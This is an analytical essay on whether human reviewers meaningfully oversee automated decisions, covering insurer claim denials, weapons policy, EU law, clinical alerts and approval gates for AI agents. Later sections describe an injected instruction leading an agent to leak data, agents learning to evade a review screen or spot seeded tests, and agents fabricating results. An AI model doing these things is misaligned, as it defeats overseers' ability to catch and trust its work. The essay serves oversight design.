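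## What do employers, commanders and laws ask of the person who approves?

The person who approves also has something to gain or lose from each decision. Refusing a proposal holds up the work, and the reviewer usually has to explain the refusal. Approving needs no explanation, and if the proposal turns out to be bad, the reviewer can say that the machine recommended it.

Suppose each refusal takes two hours of delay and explanation, while the employer loses 200 hours if a bad proposal is carried out. The employer should want a refusal whenever the chance that the proposal is bad is above 1%. But suppose the reviewer bears the two hours personally and expects to bear only ten hours of the damage, because people will partly blame the machine and may never trace the harm. That reviewer will refuse only when the chance is above 20%. They will approve everything in between, even if they read each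 proposal carefully and judge the odds correctly.

Employers can widen this gap by rewarding speed or agreement with the machine. Patients have accused two large American health insurers of something similar. In both cases, the computer's output favors ending or refusing payment, so the insurer pays only if a doctor vetoes it.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's PxDx software marks a claim for denial if Cigna doesn't cover the test or treatment for the diagnosis listed. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims using PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors didn't see the patients' records.

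One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. At 1.2 seconds each, that takes 20 hours. At four minutes each, it would take 4,000 hours, or about 25 doctors working full time, so anyone who insisted on opening the files would have fallen far behind. One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test, which the patient's own doctor had ordered because of persistent bone pain. The test had confirmed a deficiency.

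Cigna told reporters in 2023 that PxDx matches codes for common, low-cost procedures and speeds up payment to doctors. It also said the review doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. That does lower the stakes, though patients may still have to pay the bill. It is a weaker defense of the review itself, because the doctor has nothing to add if matching the codes settles the question, and 1.2 seconds is too short to consider anything else.

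Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Judge Dale Drozd later narrowed the case and accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. A patient who receives a denial letter signed by a doctor can't easily tell how the company reached the decision.

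Two plaintiffs were still pursuing the case in August 2026, when both sides requested slightly later deadlines in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The proposed schedule gave the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask to represent a larger class of patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut, so a ruling on whether these reviews were adequate may not come for a long time.

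### UnitedHealth and the forecast

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses nH Predict to estimate how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving the hospital, by comparing the patient with similar people in a database of six million. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the tool for the health news site STAT, in articles reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) summarizes their finding that naviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later narrowed it to 1%.

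The algorithm projected 16.6 days for an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. A 3% margin on that is about 12 hours, and a 1% margin is about four. If the target applied to a manager's average instead of each patient, there would be a little more room for one slow recovery. With 20 such patients, a 1% margin comes to just over three days, and a single patient who needed an extra week would take about twice that.

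The woman's insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on day 17, when she still couldn't dress herself or use the bathroom without help. A naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate two days before the denial, and a federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative." This happened in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. One case can't show how most doctors used the forecast.

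In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which draws heavily on STAT's reporting, the patients suing UnitedHealth allege that the company disciplines and fires employees who depart from the forecast. They also claim that the tool has a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal are reversed. But by their own account only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and those who do probably have unusually strong cases, so the reversal rate isn't the error rate. The low appeal rate matters more for the reviewer's incentives, because if it is even roughly right, a doctor who wrongly denies care will almost never hear about it.

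In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group disputes the central allegation, saying that only physicians deny coverage, case by case, and that they don't rely on nH Predict. Its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians. Coordinators use nH Predict's forecast to help set the date of the next review, though the company says they ultimately decide the schedule.

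In principle this protects patients, since a coordinator can approve alone but needs a doctor to deny. But even by the company's account, the forecast influences when someone asks whether the patient should leave. And if coordinators lose credit for days beyond the forecast, they have a reason to refer a doubtful case to a doctor instead of approving it. More patients would then face a possible denial, even if no one told the doctors to follow the algorithm.

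How naviHealth evaluated its staff is therefore central to the case. UnitedHealth resisted handing over most of the records on this, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March requires it to produce documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors going back to November 2017. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the allegation, but stricter reviews by naviHealth's staff, unrelated to the algorithm, could also explain it.

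The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. It dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two proceed based on UnitedHealth's contracts, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The patients say in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that they overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review it promised. According to the *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September, the court let the company amend its defense and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The motion to certify a class was still to come.

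### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person absorbs the damage, which protects the system's reputation.

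An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, so the driver had no colleague beside her who might have noticed. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had given her a monitoring job that people do badly.

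A reviewer can share the blame with the machine in routine cases and still be its crumple zone after a disaster. Most bad approvals never come to light, and for those the machine's recommendation is a good enough excuse. After a disaster, investigators look for the last person who could have stopped it, as the Army board did when it recommended a reprimand for Patriot's tactical director. A severe penalty that comes at most once in a career probably does little to improve routine decisions.

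An employer can benefit from a reviewer who catches no mistakes. A doctor's signature may satisfy a regulator, and a safety driver may take the blame for a crash, whether or not either could have prevented the harm. Giving reviewers enough time and training to catch mistakes costs more, and the employer has less reason to pay for it if someone else will bear the consequences.

### Judgment over weapons

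The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013 through Article 36, a British campaign group, and soon became common at United Nations talks. Governments have never agreed on a definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in 2018 with two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, which they call tracking. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system and understood both what it could do and their own responsibility for it.

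The 2003 Patriot shootdowns of friendly jets show what each condition adds. The launch against the Tornado failed the tracking condition, because everyone involved would have wanted to spare a friendly jet. In the F/A-18 case, investigators could identify the officer whose order led to the launch, but he apparently lacked the understanding that the tracing condition requires.

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise such levels of judgment over the use of force. American diplomats explained in 2018 that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and when to activate a weapon, without approving each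 shot.

The directive does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, but most must pass a review by senior officials before development and another before fielding. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised defenses against saturation attacks. The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators, and controls they can readily understand. A console that hid the effect of "bring your launchers to ready" would seem to fall short of that last requirement.

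The 2023 version was still in force in mid-2026, and its key phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Even the term "autonomous weapons" remains in dispute, Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to add some detail in its draft of the annual defense bill, finished on 10 June. The draft would write the "appropriate levels" requirement and the review process into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer drop them by revising a directive. It would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. At the same time, the committee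 urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It could record mistaken shots that crews stop in time, which Hawley's count of Patriot engagements would leave out. But the Pentagon office that would check whether the systems work in realistic conditions faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

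In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should set limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes," while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that such weapons might one day prove necessary but that current AI was not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon said that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses were acceptable. When Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

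The difference could matter in practice, even though both sides said they didn't want such weapons for now. The main restriction is a policy the Pentagon can rewrite, so "lawful" covers a lot. Anthropic's exclusion would still have applied to its own models after such a rewrite. But it would not have guaranteed a careful review, because even a hurried approval like those reported in Gaza involves a human.

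The number of these decisions is likely to grow. Vincent (2026) reports plans for a new headquarters for drones and robotic weapons, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The deadlines Vincent lists include choosing a commander and setting up careers in robotics, but none concerns the directive or how well operators catch errors.

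### European rules for civil decisions

European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a version of this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency.

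A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which then declined to explain in detail how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise neither company might owe the woman a proper explanation, since SCHUFA wouldn't count as deciding anything and the bank didn't know how the score worked.

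The judgment is based on what determines the outcome rather than on who formally decides, much like Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. As with any low veto rate, near-constant agreement doesn't prove that the bank's staff weren't thinking, but the woman needs a right to an explanation whether or not they were. The veto rate's weakness as evidence would matter more if banks tried to escape the ruling by having employees reject a few recommendations for show, which would raise the rate without improving anybody's judgment.

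Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of "automation bias". Under Article 26, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

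Knowing about automation bias does little to prevent it. Planted errors misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial despite their recent training. Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on certain biometric identifications, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A second person helps if they look at separate evidence, but two people who compare the same blurry photograph may make the same mistake.

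These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), gives both dates.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

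Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and finds that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and their interventions often don't improve the outcome. Green also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that couldn't justify letting an algorithm decide alone may get approval for the same algorithm once a person has to sign off on its decisions.

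Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, extend this worry to police forces that use general-purpose AI. A face-matching tool is either right or wrong about a match, but a summary of a witness statement can mislead through what it omits, even if every sentence is true. An officer may have no clear standard to check the summary against, and fluent writing can make a poor one look sound. Relins and Birks want police to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until better evidence exists. Their claim that accuracy cannot be measured for open-ended output seems too strong, since a tester can at least count invented facts, though omissions are much harder to score.

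The best reply to Green is that a named approver gives the public someone to question. An algorithm can't testify or lose a medical license. The UnitedHealth case partly supports this, because the legal claims that survived rest on the company's promise that staff and physicians would decide. Requiring human review can therefore be useful in court even when the review is poor.

But this kind of accountability works only after the harm, and only if it reaches whoever controlled the conditions of the review. The patients are suing UnitedHealth rather than the individual doctors, and UnitedHealth set the staffing and any targets. In Tempe, the driver received the criminal penalty, not the company. Naming an approver helps when it leads investigators to the employer. Otherwise the approver may take the blame for conditions the employer controlled.

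Green's alternative is to make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. They would have to show that it suits the task and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way, then submit both to public review. None of the other rules clearly demands that evidence:

| Rule or proposal | What it requires of human review | Must anyone show that reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
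| State insurance rules, as Rucker and colleagues describe them | A doctor examines the claim before a medical denial | No |
| EU data protection law after SCHUFA | A person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent people can understand, reverse and stop the system | Not explicitly |
| Directive 3000.09 | Trained operators, usable controls, realistic tests | Partly, if the tests include errors for operators to catch |
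| Senate committee draft | Means to intervene, realistic tests, records of failures and near misses | Partly, but it sets no catch rate |
| Green's proposal | Evidence that the planned oversight works, before use | Yes |

His standard would be hard to meet. A small agency might not have enough cases with known answers to run a convincing test, and a system that passes in March may have changed by June. Public review also takes time, and meanwhile people live with the errors of the process the algorithm was meant to replace. These are reasons to match the evidence to the stakes, but they don't excuse an organization that handles 300,000 cases in two months. It could easily insert a few hundred claims that deserve payment and count how many its doctors approve.

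## Which designs keep the human's authority real?

Changing an approval step can help reviewers catch more problems, but it can also delay good work or take time they need for other tasks. Hospitals have the longest record of such changes, because they have spent years trying to get clinicians to act on drug warnings.

### Fewer, ranked requests

The simplest remedy for too many warnings is to show fewer of them. One urban medical center stopped displaying drug-interaction warnings of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. The share of orders that triggered any medication warning fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the acceptance rate rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. With about 240,000 orders in each five-month period, clinicians probably accepted fewer warnings in total, roughly 3,280 before the change and 2,910 after it. About 22,600 more orders went through without an interruption. The change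 was worthwhile if the 370 lost acceptances were unimportant, but we can't tell that from an acceptance rate.

A hospital can also rank its warnings by severity, so that the most severe ones look different or require more of the clinician. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital whose software ranked them and 34% at the other. The 100% rate suggests that the software may have blocked those orders outright, leaving clinicians nothing to decide.

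*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports similar results from a hospital with three alert levels. Mandatory alerts stopped the prescription 96.9% of the time, warnings 54.2%, and reminders 1%. Whoever assigns the levels therefore determines many of the outcomes. Prescriptions for the wrong condition were more likely to go through because the hospital had downgraded alerts about them to reminders.

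Ranking warnings looks less useful across many hospitals. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on warning design. They excluded designs that block orders, and counted a warning as accepted only if the clinician changed the prescription. Acceptance did not appear to rise when designs ranked warnings, offered shortcuts for common corrections or required a reason for overriding. It appeared to rise only when designs matched warnings to the recipient's job, for example by sending some to pharmacists.

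That finding rests on few studies. Researchers who searched patients' charts for a later change found about twice as much acceptance as those who counted clicks, so Hussain and colleagues compared only the 22 studies that had searched charts. Only seven of these tested something other than a pop-up aimed at the prescriber, and four of the seven involved pharmacists. Ray and colleagues found that most researchers in this area measure acceptance without checking whether the warning was right. Ranking warnings may help mainly when a higher rank changes what the clinician has to do, rather than just the color of the box.

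### Blocking the order

In a randomized trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger warning against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients taking warfarin. The warning, which Penn Medicine describes as a "nearly hard stop," blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

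The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the block or usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. Success meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The block succeeded in 57.2% of 194 cases, and usual practice in 13.5% of 148.

After six months, the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

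At the usual rate, clinicians in the blocked group would have abandoned about 26 orders instead of 111. The block therefore led to about 85 more abandoned orders and four delays, or one delay for about every 21 extra orders abandoned. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many serious bleeds the block prevented, which the main measure didn't track. Some of the abandoned orders may also have been correct. Strom said that about 300 patients a year at the university's two hospitals still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

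The hospitals kept the pharmacist's call, although the block had performed far better. The ten-minute limit may have been unfair to the pharmacists, since orders changed after a later conversation would not have counted.

A block works best for actions that are rarely right and can wait while someone considers an exception. For instance, a company could forbid an AI agent to delete backups and require a phone call to lift the ban. The same rule would be dangerous for an action that somebody occasionally needs within minutes.

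### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

People might rely less on a machine's answer if they had to think before seeing it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants tried to lower the carbohydrates in meals by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants chose first and could revise their choice after seeing the suggestion, some saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, and some had to wait for it.

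People were less likely to follow wrong suggestions with designs that the researchers call cognitive forcing than with screens that showed a suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy mental effort also benefited more than others, and an employer can't count on every reviewer enjoying it.

Later tests are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. When the radiologists recorded a provisional answer first, they agreed with the AI less often whether or not it was right, so they didn't become better at telling when to rely on it. The extra step didn't lengthen the task, but it made them less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues found in 2024 that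 time pressure changed which kinds of AI help were most useful on logic puzzles, so results from unhurried volunteers may not hold for reviewers under time pressure.

Before opening an agent's request at an approval gate, the reviewer could write down which files the agent should need to change. This makes sense for a few large decisions a day, provided the reviewer knows enough to form a view without the agent's account. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a lighter version, in which the reviewer answers an on-screen question at high-stakes moments about what evidence would change their mind. Experience with prescribing software that requires users to enter reasons suggests that people might soon answer such questions out of habit.

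### Showing what the action would complete

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful request if the evidence of harm is in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only." Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the rule.

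Hossain and colleagues gave 80 unpaid volunteers one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The plainest screen showed only a short description of the action, and another added exact details such as the file and recipient. A fuller screen also showed the user's original instruction and a log of every earlier step.

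The researchers' own design contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer still had to judge whether that broke the instruction.

| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
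|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but that result is uncertain. After adjustment, people approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often with that statement than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

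Half of the requests were harmful, far more than normal. If the same rates held with eight harmful requests among 400 a day, replacing the short description with the combined effect would stop about 2.5 more harmful requests and about 23 more harmless ones. That would be worthwhile for patient records but not for routine edits. However, people who rarely see a harmful request would probably approve more of both kinds.

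Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitoring software that would have to write these statements. It records what the agent does, ignores the agent's own account, and traces each file to its sources. It flagged 107 of 120 violations. When the software blocked every action it flagged or couldn't assess, attack runs with unauthorized effects fell from 110 to 13 out of 240. The agent still completed 206 of 240 harmless tasks, down from 214. But when the software's records were incomplete, the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks.

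These results, from two small language models, support letting software stop clear violations and send the cases it can't settle to a person. But people may believe a confident statement of the combined effect even when it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues didn't test this, and they call for a study that deliberately includes wrong summaries.

### Rules that people write in advance

A standing rule could save the reviewer from deciding the same request repeatedly, but in Yan's experiment, participants who wrote such rules blocked only about 40% of the assistant's unrequested actions, compared with about 60% among those who approved every action individually. The adjusted gap was 20 percentage points, or 25 without the rule-writers Yan recruited separately.

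The rules caused little of the damage. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 themselves, after choosing rules that told the assistant to ask. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but once the time spent writing them is included, they saved only about 13 seconds out of 142, a difference that could easily be chance.

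A "never" rule on reading private data would have blocked both of the assistant's attempts without stopping any necessary work, because both went beyond its tasks. Only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose it. The other 25 couldn't have known this in advance, and their caution was reasonable, because "never" rules in other categories blocked 11 necessary actions.

For another 44 participants, a language model allowed eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, for them to review. They blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, not far below the rate in the group that reviewed every action, and answered far fewer prompts. The model had made each decision once, before the study, so the result shows what good screening can do but not how reliably a model would screen well.

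Yan suggests that a system could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions, such as always allowing messages to a particular recipient, and ask the user to confirm them. The experiment didn't test this. A rule learned from careless approvals would make those approvals permanent, so somebody should check the earlier decisions before adopting the rule.

### When the reviewer doesn't answer

A reviewer may not respond because they are asleep, in a meeting or unsure. The designer has to decide whether silence counts as refusal or consent, as with Patriot's two modes. Refusal is the safer default unless waiting is dangerous, as it could have been for the four patients in Pennsylvania.

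The default can also depend on whether someone can undo the action. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterward. The experiment didn't test this idea either. An agent would still have to wait for the user's approval before sending a payment or publishing a file.

Designers can make more actions reversible. For example, an agent can work on a copy, and a reviewer can examine all the changes together before they replace the original. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of batch review because it lets people judge related actions together. The reviewer makes one longer decision instead of dozens of hurried ones, and may notice combined effects that no single step would show. In the earlier customer records example, the agent could keep the old database running until someone had approved the new one.

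Copies cost money, and merging them gets harder the longer the reviewer takes. Actions also have to stay reversible for longer than it takes to notice the harm, and some users in Zhong and colleagues' reports never noticed it. Restoring a backup also can't undo a leak.

### Who does the reviewing

Involving pharmacists seemed to help, perhaps partly because a pharmacist who receives a warning didn't write the order and has no plan of their own to defend. Hussain and colleagues also suggest that tactful delivery of advice and the benefits of delegation might matter.

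Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody should review a system's output if they benefit from approving it. They also recommend removing targets that reward volume over scrutiny. The insurance doctors who denied claims in 1.2 seconds worked for the company that saved money when they agreed with the software.

The person reviewing a coding agent's work is usually the user who wants it finished. A company could send its most dangerous changes to someone outside the project, but that person would need time to understand them. They might also refuse too much if they took the blame for accidents and gained nothing from good work, so their employer should count wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals. After 2003, the Air Force's restriction on Patriot prevented further mistakes largely by keeping the system from firing.

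Another option is to add a second reviewer. If two people each caught 80% of bad proposals and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 96%. If each caught 15%, together they would catch 28%. In practice, a misleading summary tends to fool both. Reviewers of different kinds, such as a person and a classifier, can share blind spots too. In Anthropic's test, people caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's.

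A second reviewer should examine different evidence from the first, such as the raw log instead of the agent's summary, and decide without knowing the first reviewer's answer. A second review doubles the labor, so most organizations could use it only for their most consequential decisions.

### Seeded tests

Airports have long used seeded tests, in which known bad cases are mixed in with real ones, to measure how many threats their baggage screeners catch. Threat image projection software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software tells screeners that the object was artificial if they report it, or that they missed it if they clear the bag. The airport knows which bags contained a planted threat, so it can calculate a catch rate even though real bombs almost never appear.

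Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez used four months of these records in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016). Screeners missed more planted threats on longer shifts with a heavy flow of bags, and detection began to decline within the first ten minutes. Planted threats can also improve performance by making targets less rare.

The test becomes misleading if screeners learn to recognize the planted images. An inserted object may look unnaturally sharp, or the software may reuse pictures from a small library. Suppose a screener recognizes half of the planted threats and catches all of them, but catches only 60% of other threats, planted or real. The measured catch rate will be 80%, although the screener catches only 60% of real threats.

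Good results on images may also be weak evidence of how well the rest of the checkpoint works. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered more than X-ray screening, so their results aren't directly comparable with the image results.

An AI agent might recognize planted cases too. If the agent writes the summaries that reviewers read, it could describe the planted cases frankly and its own proposals more favorably. The reviewer would then pass the test and still miss the agent's bad proposals. To prevent this, planted cases should look like real ones to both the reviewer and the agent, including in their timing. The organization also has to make sure that a planted case can't do damage if a reviewer approves it.

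Mitchell and colleagues, who call these cases canaries, suggest giving a reviewer who misses one a break, different work or more training. They would also test the agent, for example by asking it to summarize a deliberately deleted file. An honest agent would report that it couldn't find the file. They cite research in which agents hid such failures by inventing results or fabricating files.

### A gate with 400 proposals a day

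Suppose a system makes 400 proposals a day, eight of them bad, and one reviewer has 480 minutes to check them. Checking every proposal leaves the reviewer 72 seconds for each. If they catch 15% of the bad ones at that pace, they stop an average of 1.2 a day.

Now suppose that separate screening software selects 40 proposals for review, including seven of the eight bad ones. The reviewer has 12 minutes for each. If the catch rate rises to 80%, they stop 5.6 bad proposals a day. Both catch rates are assumptions, but the reviewer would do better than before as long as they caught more than about 17% of the seven bad proposals.

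The screen's weakness is that it lets the other 360 proposals through unread. If the system is rewarded for finishing tasks, it may learn in training which features trigger a review. It might, for example, split a large deletion into small ones, until only two of the eight bad proposals reach the reviewer.

| | Check all 400 | Check the 40 selected | Check the 40 selected, after the system learns what the screen selects |
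|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 72 seconds | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Bad proposals the reviewer sees | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Share of those the reviewer catches | 15% | 80% | 80% |
| Bad proposals stopped | 1.2 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Bad proposals that go ahead | 6.8 | 2.4 | 6.4 |

The reviewer in the last column is just as careful and still catches 80% of the bad proposals they see, so seeded tests among the 40 would show no problem. A manager might welcome the fall in refusals as a sign that the system had improved.

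Random checks of the other 360 can reveal the problem. Suppose the reviewer examines ten of them a day, chosen at random in a way the system can't predict or influence, and catches 80% of any bad ones. While the screen works, only one of the 360 is bad, so 20 working days of checks would find about 0.4 bad proposals on average. Once the system has learned what the screen selects, six of the 360 are bad, and the same checks would find about 2.7 on average, with a 93% chance of finding at least one. Finding one wouldn't prove that the screen had failed, since the checks have a 36% chance of finding at least one even when it works, but finding three would be a good reason to investigate.

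These checks are useful mainly for measurement, because even with six bad proposals among the 360, ten random checks would stop only about one every week and a half. The organization would then have to repair the screen and keep the new rules out of the system's training.

Seeded cases are still needed to check whether the reviewer really catches 80%. If the reviewer refuses 80 of 100 seeded cases, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or four percentage points. The 95% margin of error, which accounts only for chance, is about twice that, so the true rate probably lies between 72% and 88%. The margin would be about 16 points with 25 cases and about four with 400.

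At two seeded cases a day, it would take 50 working days to reach 100 cases. At 12 minutes each, the two seeded cases and ten random checks would take 144 minutes a day, leaving 8.4 minutes for each of the 40 selected proposals. If that reduced the reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 70%, they would stop 4.9 bad proposals a day instead of 5.6. In return, the organization would learn whether the screen or the reviewer had stopped catching bad proposals.

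### Ideas that still need testing

Mitchell and colleagues collect many of these designs in an inventory, which also covers training, scheduling and ways to detect a tired reviewer. It draws on research from several fields, but they mark two of the entries as new proposals. The evidence for the others varies:

| Idea | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a view first | The reviewer decides before seeing the agent's recommendation | Mixed results from experiments with AI advice |
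| Returning to manual work | The reviewer regularly does the task without AI | Promising in a flight simulator |
| Tracking time and refusals | Software flags reviews that stay quick as the work gets harder | Plausible, but easier proposals can look like fatigue |
| Tracking requests for evidence | Software flags reviewers who stop asking questions when stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
| Comparing the agent's style with fatigue | Auditors check whether requests become more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer tires | New proposal, untested |
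| "Guardian agents" | Another AI watches for signs of poor review and alerts someone | A suggestion without results |

In a 1996 simulator study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, participants who took over an automated engine-monitoring task for ten minutes detected more automation failures after handing it back. An organization could copy this by occasionally giving reviewers a complete task to do themselves, though this would slow the work.

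Tracking reviewers is riskier because, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, an employer could use the same records to judge their performance. Reviewers who know they are tracked might also leave a request open for a few minutes without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several designs but haven't tested any combination.

### Keeping approvals out of the reward

Training a system on the records from an approval gate rewards the bad proposals that reviewers mistakenly approve, even though each approval seems to identify a good one. If careful reviewers catch 80% of bad proposals, training still rewards the other 20%. Over many rounds, this could train the system to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

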